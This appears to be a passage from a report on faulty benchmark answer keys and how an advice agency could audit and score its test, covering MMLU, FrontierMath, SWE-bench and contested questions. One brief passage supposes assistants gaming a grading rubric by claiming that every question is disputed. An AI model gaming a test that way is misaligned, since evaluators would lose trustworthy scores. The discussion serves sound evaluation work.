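Two parsers built in the same way may make the same mistakes, so the second should use a different method. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. Its decisions matched their reference labels for 98.5% of answers on MMLU, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching. An error rate of 1.5% would still mean seven or eight misjudged answers on a 500-item test. The agency should therefore use such a model to find disagreements for staff to read and settle.

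### Whether format should count

An assistant that ignores a format instruction has made a real mistake and arguably should lose the mark. If the agency's software used the letter to fill in a form, a correct answer in the wrong place would be useless.

A single score doesn't show whether an assistant lost marks for bad advice or bad formatting. Suppose one assistant gets 440 questions right and 60 wrong, all in the requested format. Another gets 490 right but puts 50 of those in the wrong format. A strict parser gives both 440, although the second gives much better advice and may need only a clearer prompt or a little more training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used further training to cut one model's share of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%. Under strict scoring, a developer could gain marks this way without improving the advice.

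Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important skill, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for knowledge or reasoning. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to measure that skill. The agency's benchmark isn't meant to either, since tenants will read the assistant's advice as ordinary text and never ask for a multiple-choice letter. The agency should therefore publish one score for correct answers, however the assistant writes them, and another for the share of answers in the requested format. If the assistant later has to pass its answers to other software, the agency can set a separate pass mark for format and test it with that software.

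Empty responses should still count against the main score, because a tenant who gets a blank reply hasn't been advised. In Pagadala and colleagues' search experiments, Nemotron gave no readable answer in 118 of 203 attempts. A better parser could have recovered only 23 of those, which had an answer line in bold, while 92 were empty.

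## Finding and repairing wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect parser marks a correct answer as incorrect. A wrong key can also give credit for mistakes, as when the rival assistant gained 12 marks by repeating the agency's outdated answers.

### Where wrong keys come from

Some wrong keys are copying errors. Students helped collect MMLU's questions from free websites, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) cites one question whose answer is B in the source but C in MMLU. Experts who rechecked part of MMLU for that paper found some kind of error in 57% of the virology questions they examined. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models taking statistics exams, describes a key that listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order.

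Later benchmarks inherit these mistakes when they reuse the questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors in newer tests back to GSM8K and to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Some of the errors recurred in many generated variants of one item.

Mechanical labelling causes a different kind of error. Benchmarks for model judges often consist of pairs of answers, with one labelled as better, and a program may assign the label by rule. It might pick the answer that obeys a formatting instruction, even if the other answer does what the user wanted. In one item that Land and Bikel highlight, the answer labelled as better contained the claim that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

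Outdated keys are probably the agency's biggest risk, since governments change benefit rules often.

Sometimes a question is missing information needed to answer it. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and had to edit 14.6% of them. One problem was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but there was no figure. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the diagram, and the judge marked this response wrong because the answer key was 23.

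The key may be incomplete. Another Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but $(9,2)$ also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general answer that covered every pair, but one of the two judges marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct. Ballon and colleagues had read every problem twice during the clean-up without checking the reference answers. They later examined 100 cases where the two judges disagreed and found wrong or incomplete keys in 11 of them.

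For agents and programming tasks, software tests replace the answer key, and they can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts check 112 tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The experts disagreed with the test's result on 11 of them. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled bookings. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The agent passed because the test required the database to stay unchanged.

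### An audit step by step

The agency could audit its 500 four-option questions like this:

1. Run several models on all the questions and flag those where most of the best models reject the key. Suppose there are 40.
2. Pick 60 of the other 460 questions at random and shuffle them in with the 40, so that reviewers can't tell which ones are under suspicion.
3. Have two advisers answer all 100 separately, without seeing the key, the models' answers or each other's work. They look up the current rule and note the page and its date. They may also reply that no option is right, that several are, or that the question leaves out something they need.
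4. Wherever an adviser's answer differs from the key, show a third adviser the key, both answers and the sources, and ask for a decision.
5. Correct the key if an official source settles the matter. Otherwise rewrite the question or remove it. Contested items need different treatment.
6. Release the result as a new version with a list of changes, keep the old version available, and rescore every assistant.

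The random sample in the second step can change the plan. Suppose the third adviser confirms 14 wrong keys among the 40 flagged questions and two among the 60 chosen at random. At the random sample's rate, about 13 of the 400 unread questions would also have wrong keys, though with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 46. The agency would then have good reason to read all 400.

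The sample also catches errors that flagging can't. A question is flagged when models' answers disagree with its key, so it won't be flagged if the models and the key follow the same outdated rule. Flagging alone might have missed the 12 questions that helped the rival assistant.

The agency's test is small enough to review in full. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes each. At that pace, the agency's 500 questions would take about 90 hours, although looking up benefit rules in several countries could take longer. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects (Truong, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*), and reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours. Choosing the right questions to review therefore matters more for larger benchmarks.

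If the agency corrects only an answer key, it can rescore saved answers, but if it rewrites a question, every assistant has to answer it again. The agency should settle the rules for correcting and removing questions before it sees whose score will change, and it shouldn't compare scores from different versions. Repairs tend to raise scores, so a pass mark set on the old version may no longer set the same standard.

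### Flagging the keys that every model rejects

The simplest way to find answer keys that may be wrong is to look for questions that almost no model gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, then checked each one against the original exam. It found two wrong keys, both among the 25 flagged questions from one exam. The other flagged questions were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

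Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, tried a stricter version on MMLU in a preprint of December 2026. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for questions where all 12 chose the same answer but the answer key gave a different one. They found 69, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

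One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

A unanimous rejection was excellent evidence of a wrong key on this test, but many wrong keys weren't unanimously rejected. *Are We Done with MMLU?* had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys. Relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

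These figures also give a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The experts and the models together found 114, which would leave more than 40 undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if the experts and the models tend to notice the same obvious errors.

### Item response theory

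A unanimity check can miss a wrong key when one weak model happens to pick the keyed answer. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can still detect the error from which models match the key. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel used a version of the theory that gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each item $i$ a curve. The probability that the model matches the key is

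$$P_{im}=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c_i$ and a very strong one with probability $d_i$. The item's difficulty, $b_i$, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between the two, and $a_i$ is the steepness of the curve. A hard question with a correct key has a high $b_i$ but a $d_i$ near 1, because the best models do eventually get it right. With a wrong key, $d_i$ is usually near zero.

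Estimating $d_i$ directly turned out to be unreliable, because the fitting process sometimes settled on the wrong curve. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice. One fit sets $d_i$ to 1, so the curve has to rise with ability, and the other sets it to 0, so the curve has to fall. Their score is the difference in how well the two curves explain the results:

$$\text{score}_i=L_i^{\text{falling}}-L_i^{\text{rising}}$$

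where $L_i$ is each curve's average log-likelihood per model, a standard measure of fit that is higher when the curve gives the observed results a higher probability. A positive score flags the item.

In a simplified case, five of ten weak models match the key, but only one of ten strong models does. A curve that can't fall fits best when flat at 30%, the overall average, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A curve that falls from 50% for the weak models to 10% for the strong ones gives −0.51. The falling curve scores 0.10 higher, so the item goes on the list. A check for unanimity would have missed it because six of the 20 models matched the key.

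The method used answers from 114 models to flag 874 of 19,164 items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, excluding those with no clear right answer, 95% had wrong labels. Most of the benefit comes from relying on the strongest models. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%, while counting all 114 models equally reached 73.5%.

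People didn't check all the labels behind the 95% figure, so it should be treated with some caution. GPT-5.4 classified labels as wrong after combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the flagging method and the model that checked it could both be wrong about the same item. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the panel and got almost the same ranking, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the models.

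The list also misses faulty items. Three per cent of the unflagged items is more than 500, compared with about 700 faulty items among those flagged. Land and Bikel also had to remove 1,685 items before fitting the curves because all the models, except those built to score answers, had responded identically, leaving nothing to compare. For some of these items, all of those models had rejected the key, so a tester has to check for unanimous rejections separately.

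The method works less well with fewer models. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Counting rejections by the best models did about as well with 15 models and slightly better with seven. The agency has perhaps a dozen assistants to test, so it should use the simple count. The curves are better suited to people with results from dozens of models.

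### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its history shows that an error estimate can be far from the truth even when experts review the problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which typically take specialists hours or days. Each problem has an exact answer that a computer can check, and expert mathematicians reviewed every one for correctness and ambiguity.

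When Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it had arranged second reviews of a random sample of its problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that about one problem in 20 had errors that needed correcting, a rate they compared to that of other major benchmarks. They planned more reviews and payments to people who found errors.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review of the problems.

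The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June 2026 and addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350. Seven of the 12 removals came from Tier 4, the 50 hardest problems. The first version is still available, so anyone can see which version an older score refers to.

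Bad luck in the 2024 sample is unlikely to explain the gap. If a third of the problems had fatal errors at that time, even a sample of 20 would contain one or none only about 0.3% of the time. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors or the problems added later were much worse. Missed errors seem likely to be at least part of the explanation, because a reviewer who would need days to solve a problem from scratch may only check that the author's solution looks right, and can then overlook the same thing the author did.

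Models couldn't have helped much to find wrong answer keys in 2024, when the best of them solved less than 2% of the problems. A model that fails nearly every problem can't be used to identify suspect keys. Outsiders couldn't help much either, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the current problems private. If the agency keeps its questions secret, it will face the same difficulty and should budget for more internal review.

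The errors would have substantially lowered strong models' scores. FrontierMath answers are designed to be nearly impossible to guess, and a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the key is wrong. If a third of the keys had been wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each task comes from an open-source project where programmers have already fixed the fault. The model gets the original report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes both the tests that came with the human fix, which it isn't shown, and older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

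The original SWE-bench tasks had many known faults, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them. Three engineers examined each task independently, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which was soon a standard measure of progress in coding. By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

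OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict and rejected fixes that worked. One task was to make a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer had chosen but that was not in the task description. A model that solved the problem using a different function name failed immediately.

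In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the task hadn't asked for. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one fault in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The human programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the other tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, slightly above the 80.9% that models had already reached. The audit doesn't measure how many of the easier tasks had overly lax tests, since o3 would have passed those tasks.

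OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had also found less evidence that models had seen SWE-Bench Pro's answers in training. But it too took its tasks automatically from the history of software projects, so its tests could have the same faults.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, showed that they did. An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks,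 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The true share could be higher, because neither review included any of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have shown how much the filter had missed.

Models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Scores can therefore be too low because of strict tests and too high because of lax ones, and the two errors may not cancel out or affect every model equally.

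OpenAI would have avoided recommending a second faulty benchmark if it had audited SWE-Bench Pro first. Its reviewers already had a list of faults to look for. The agency should audit another organisation's test before replacing its own with it.

### When models audit the keys

The AI-assisted reviews of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro found errors that earlier expert reviews had missed or that nobody had looked for. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents were more cautious than the engineers. But models can agree on a wrong answer, and an auditor that makes the same mistake may replace a correct key with a wrong one.

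Suppose a government changes the deadline for reporting a lodger's rent from three months to one, and the agency updates its answer key the same week. All 12 assistants learned the old rule from thousands of web pages, so their answers disagree with the new key. Item response theory would be no safer, because the strongest models may be the ones that learned the old rule best. If a model with the same training data decided which answer was correct, the agency would restore the outdated answer, and every assistant's score would rise.

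Unanimous answers to medical questions can often be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined cases where eight candidate answers to a question all agreed. The published key contradicted them in 13.4% of these cases on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, and in 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. Some of the contradicting keys may be wrong, but hardly all of them. Unanimous disagreement with MMLU's keys was a reliable sign of wrong keys, probably because the questions were well within the abilities of the 12 models. On questions that models usually get wrong, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an error in the key.

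A November 2026 audit of medical keys tried to guard against this. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of 612 questions, chosen by how 12 of the 14 models had answered. They shuffled three groups of questions together and hid the models' answers from the auditor, which answered each question itself before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged key. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, and 125 of the 136 flags stood.

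| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Ambiguous, flawed, or another answer equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All 12 models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| All 12 models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 keys were plainly wrong or outdated. The other questions were ambiguous, flawed or had two equally good answers, so changing the keyed letter wouldn't have fixed them. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking changed only in that two DeepSeek models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart.

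The audit also shows why the answer most models prefer shouldn't automatically replace the key. On 94 of the questions that all 12 models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer, but the second reviewer chose that answer in only 45 cases. On MMLU, by contrast, the models' shared answer had been right in 61 of the 63 settled cases.

A check of the random sample of 60 questions found no wrong keys, but the error rate among the questions that all 12 models solved could still be as high as about 5%. The three groups also left out questions where the four leading models all chose the same answer, the key marked it wrong, and a weaker model matched the key. Under item response theory, this pattern is the most suspicious.

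Telling a second model to defend the key may not make it independent enough. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate didn't change any of 746 unanimous answers. When shown documents with evidence against their answers, the models gave up 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones.

Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions, with both AI reviewers' reasons, for clinicians to check. The agency should likewise let models search for suspicious keys and collect the relevant official pages, but have an adviser read those pages and decide the correct key.

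### When a model solves a broken item

A model that passes a broken item may have been trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. The model had learned about the human programmers' solution in training, and its written reasoning mentioned that they might have added the parameter around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

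OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models and test what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

Wrong keys can expose the same problem in question-and-answer tests. Land and Bikel checked how often six models built to score other models' answers agreed with labels that the audit had flagged as wrong. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or tuned it to do well on them. But the model could also have learned the same flawed labelling rule elsewhere. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data, so they treat the result as a reason to investigate.

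How strongly a match with a wrong key suggests that an assistant has seen the test depends on why the key is wrong. The rival assistant that repeated 12 of the agency's outdated answers may have learned the old rules from ordinary web pages. Matching a copying slip is better evidence, since no web page would lead an assistant to that particular wrong letter. Suppose eight of the agency's wrong keys are slips. An assistant that knows the rules should match almost none of them, and one that guesses should match about two. Guessing would produce seven or more matches only about 0.04% of the time, so an assistant with that many has probably seen the key. The agency should keep a private record of its slips after it corrects them, and check each assistant's saved answers against it.

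## Scoring questions on which informed people disagree

Even after the agency corrects the mistakes in its test's answer keys, two advisers will still choose different answers to some questions after looking up the same rules and reading each other's notes. These contested questions have no single right answer, so the agency has to score them some other way. Other questions only look contested and need different fixes.

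### Four causes of disagreement

In this invented example, the agency's advisers disagree about four questions:

- *How long does a tenant have to report a lodger's rent?* The rule is one month, but one adviser misreads the options and picks three. She corrects herself as soon as she sees her answer. This is a rater's mistake.
- *A tenant on housing benefit wants to take in a lodger. What should she do first?* Some advisers say she should tell the benefits office, and others say she should ask her landlord. The question is ambiguous because it doesn't mention whether her tenancy agreement allows lodgers.
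- *How much notice must a landlord give before raising the rent?* One adviser says one month and another says three. Each is right about a different country, so the answer depends on the place.
- *A tenant owes two months' rent. Her landlord offers to cancel the debt if she moves out within a month. Should she accept?* Six of ten advisers say no, because a home is harder to replace than a debt is to repay. Four say yes, because a court might evict her anyway and leave her with the debt. They know the same facts and rules but weigh the risks differently.

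Only the question about the debt is a contested item. The question about rent increases also leaves out a fact, but naming the country turns it into a separate question for each country, with its own answer key.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack context, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". If the agency's raters disagreed about whether an answer was "helpful", more facts about the tenant wouldn't resolve their disagreement, but a definition of "helpful" might.

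Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express some of these differences as a formula. The label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip. Asking the same person twice helps to separate the last two. A tired rater may get a question about Venus wrong once and right the next time, while a rater without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D both times.

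The formula assumes that each item has one true label. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ between raters, so a consistent difference between raters can reflect honest opinion. They also give a test for which assumption fits a dataset better. To classify a single question, the agency needs to know why its advisers disagree.

### Sorting the disagreements

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure for separating mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Four raters read 500 pairs of English sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had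 chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

Errors of this kind appeared in 37.6% of the items. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes had caused a good deal of the disagreement, but much of it remained after they were removed. The error rate is probably higher than on an ordinary test, because the items came from a collection selected for earlier disagreement.

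An answer may be defensible even if the rater who gave it later withdraws it. In one pair of sentences, the first said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reason for saying so, but two of the other three raters thought the reason made sense.

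The agency could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Ten advisers answer each disputed question alone. They give a reason, cite any rule they used, and may mark more than one answer as defensible.
2. Staff use the reasons to rewrite the question, adding any missing facts, the country and the date.
3. A few weeks later, the advisers read all the reasons, without names or vote counts, and answer the rewritten question. Hiding the counts reduces the pressure to join the majority.

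If an adviser changes her answer because she had misread a rule, her first answer was a mistake. If everyone agrees once the question states that the tenancy agreement allows lodgers, the original question was ambiguous. If the advisers cite different countries' rules, the correct answer depends on the country. If they accept the same facts and each other's reasoning but still disagree, the question is contested.

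Each rater in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or about five minutes per item. At that pace, ten advisers each sorting the same 60 disputed questions would need about 50 hours in total, plus time to look up the rules.

### Answers that depend on a place or source

Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about three income limits in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The limits vary by state, so covering all 50 states and the District of Columbia took 153 questions. Each limit can be stated with or without a five-point income allowance. The questions specified which form to use, but Claude gave the other form in both of its attempts at 11 questions, and GPT did so for six. If the questions hadn't specified the form, an answer key that accepted only one would have marked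 defensible answers wrong.

A wrong answer can also have several possible explanations. In a follow-up, *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) examined 981 wrong Medicaid answers that nine models had each given twice. Feng first compared them only with other states' current limits, and 58.6% matched another state, as if the model had mixed up the two states. Feng then added the asked state's past limits and other official figures to the comparison. Only 33.1% now matched other states alone, and nearly all the rest of the original 58.6% also matched one of the asked state's own records.

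For example, Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025. That was Iowa's current limit and had been Oklahoma's in 2018. The answer was wrong either way, but the extra records made it unclear whether Claude had given another state's limit or Oklahoma's old one.

Some of the new matches were coincidences, because a longer list of figures is easier to match. To estimate how many, Feng shuffled each model's answers between states and repeated the comparison. The share of answers that matched only other states fell by 15.1 points with the shuffled answers and by 25.5 points with the real ones. So about 60% of the drop came from the longer list, and the rest came from a real connection between the wrong answers and the records of the state in the question.

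Checking wrong answers against more records can also raise the number that seem to come from another version of the law. On a French tax benchmark, 3.1% of wrong answers from models without a search tool at first seemed to come only from another version. The share rose to 32.6% when Feng added every other version of each article to the comparison, then fell to 21.4% when Feng also added the remaining figures from the version that applied. So if the agency reports how many wrong answers were outdated or came from another country, it should list the records it checked.

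Sometimes the answer depends on a single document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer about whether this duty covered a similar name that wasn't on the list, but answered correctly when it was given the definition.

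The people or models that write the key can make the same mistake. A model drafted Wu and Xiao's keys, and two other checks by models covered 20 questions from each of four sources. Both checks supported the key on 18 of the 20 questions about invented vocabularies and 13 of those about contracts, but on only five about a cryptocurrency exchange and three about Reddit communities' jargon. The agency could face this problem with a word such as "household", which a benefits office and a tax office may define differently. Any question that depends on such a word should quote the definition.

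### What a majority key rewards

Suppose the agency turns its advisers' six-to-four vote on the debt question into an answer key that accepts only "refuse the offer". An assistant that tells the tenant to refuse, without mentioning doubt, gets full marks. Another explains that advisers disagree, gives the main reason on each side and declines to choose. It gets zero, although it has described the advisers' views accurately. Adding the letter of the majority's answer would have earned it the mark, but the explanation would still have earned nothing. Developers who train or select assistants on such scores will therefore favour confident answers that leave out the disagreement.

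The answer key also depends on which ten advisers the agency asked. If 60% of all qualified advisers would refuse the offer, a new panel of ten would have a majority for accepting it about 17% of the time and would split evenly another 20% of the time.

Still, a single key takes little work to apply and lets evaluators score every assistant by the same standard. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that people who use human ratings to train or evaluate models usually need one target per item, so what the raters share matters more than how they differ. A majority vote can also remove individual mistakes, which caused much of the disagreement in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study.

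A few contested questions among the agency's 500 wouldn't change which of two assistants ranks higher if their scores are ten points apart, but they could change whether an assistant scoring near the pass mark passes.

### Comparing the remedies

The agency could remove the debt question. Land and Bikel give a good reason to remove some disputed items, such as those with duplicate options or two almost equally good answers. Such items may be acceptable in training data, where errors can average out over many examples, but a benchmark ranks models on the assumption that each label is correct.

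The debt question is different because tenants need advice on decisions like this. If the agency removed every contested item, its score would not measure how an assistant handles them. The score might also be misleading about which models are better. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on classifying social media content. Larger models tended to do best where human raters agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where raters disagreed.

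A second approach is to accept more than one answer. This works well for a four-option question if advisers consider two options defensible and two harmful. On the debt question, which has only two possible answers, accepting both would give every assistant the mark, with no extra credit for explaining the dispute.

To decide which answers belong in the set, the agency has to ask advisers for every answer they consider reasonable. If each adviser must pick one answer, a six-to-four vote for refusing over accepting could mean that six advisers consider only refusing reasonable and four consider only accepting reasonable, or that all ten consider both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit.

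The agency could instead ask the assistant to predict how advisers would vote, and compare its forecast with the actual shares. With two options, the squared-error score is

$$D=(f_1-h_1)^2+(f_2-h_2)^2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the forecast shares for refusing and accepting, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the advisers' actual shares. Lower is better. A 60/40 forecast scores $(0.6-0.6)^2+(0.4-0.4)^2=0$. A flat "refuse", treated as a forecast of 100/0, scores $(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.4)^2=0.32$, and a flat "accept" scores 0.72.

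This score rewards an accurate view of the split, but ten advisers give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the true share is 60% and an assistant knows this exactly. It would still lose 0.048 on average, because the votes of ten-person panels vary by chance. That is more than the 0.02 it would lose by forecasting 50/50 when the panel split six to four. The agency would need many contested questions or much larger panels to tell good forecasters from poor ones. It should also deal with advisers' mistakes before scoring, or the score will reward assistants for predicting them.

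A tenant needs to know why advisers disagree and which facts about her situation matter, so even an accurate forecast is of little use to her. The agency could therefore make this an open question and grade how the assistant describes the dispute. The rubric might give one point for saying that advisers disagree, one for giving the main reason on each side, and one for naming a fact that could settle the choice, such as whether she has somewhere else to live.

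The table compares the methods that keep the question. Each flat answer includes one reason for its own side.

| Answer | Majority key | Accepted set | Squared error (0 is best) | Description rubric (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse the offer" | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| "Accept the offer" | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Accurate account of the 60/40 dispute, with no choice | 0 | 0, unless the set includes it | 0 | 4 |

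The rubric takes more work to apply, and assistants could exploit it by claiming that advisers disagree about everything. The agency should mix in settled questions, such as the deadline for reporting a lodger's rent, and deduct points from any answer that presents them as open.

The agency would do best to keep contested questions out of the four-option test and put them in a separately scored open-ended section. The test's pass mark then depends only on questions with a defensible answer key. If the agency also wants to stop reviewing answers to contested questions, it needs a separate pass mark for that section.

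### Choosing a model judge when several ratings are defensible

If the agency uses a model judge for the open section, it has to check the judge against human ratings, which may also conflict with each other. The usual check is to have each person choose one rating and measure how often the judge's rating matches. But a person and the judge may both treat an answer as borderline and still give it different ratings.

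Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, including rating toxicity and factual consistency. They compared the usual check of a judge's quality with one that collects every reasonable rating. Judges chosen by the usual check performed up to 31% worse at later tasks, such as deciding which answers to filter out. On toxicity, the usual check ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last, while the alternative ranked Mistral Small first.

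These results partly rest on an assumption about how often people who chose one rating would also have accepted another. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate this because the human data contained only forced choices. They varied the figure across the range they had measured in the models. The experiments show that forced choices can lead to picking a bad judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

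They first recommend telling raters what to do with borderline cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, raters should mark every rating they consider reasonable. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both a forced choice and all reasonable ratings for a small sample of items. In the experiments, collecting both for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting both for the full set.

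### Moral and political questions

On moral and political questions, the choice of raters can determine the answer key. Suppose the agency asks whether the law should let landlords evict tenants in order to sell, and three-quarters of advisers from tenants' organisations say no, but only a quarter of those from landlords' organisations do. A panel of eight tenants' advisers and two landlords' advisers would average 6.5 "no" votes out of ten. Reversing the numbers would lower the average to 3.5, and the key would probably change even though the advisers' opinions had not.

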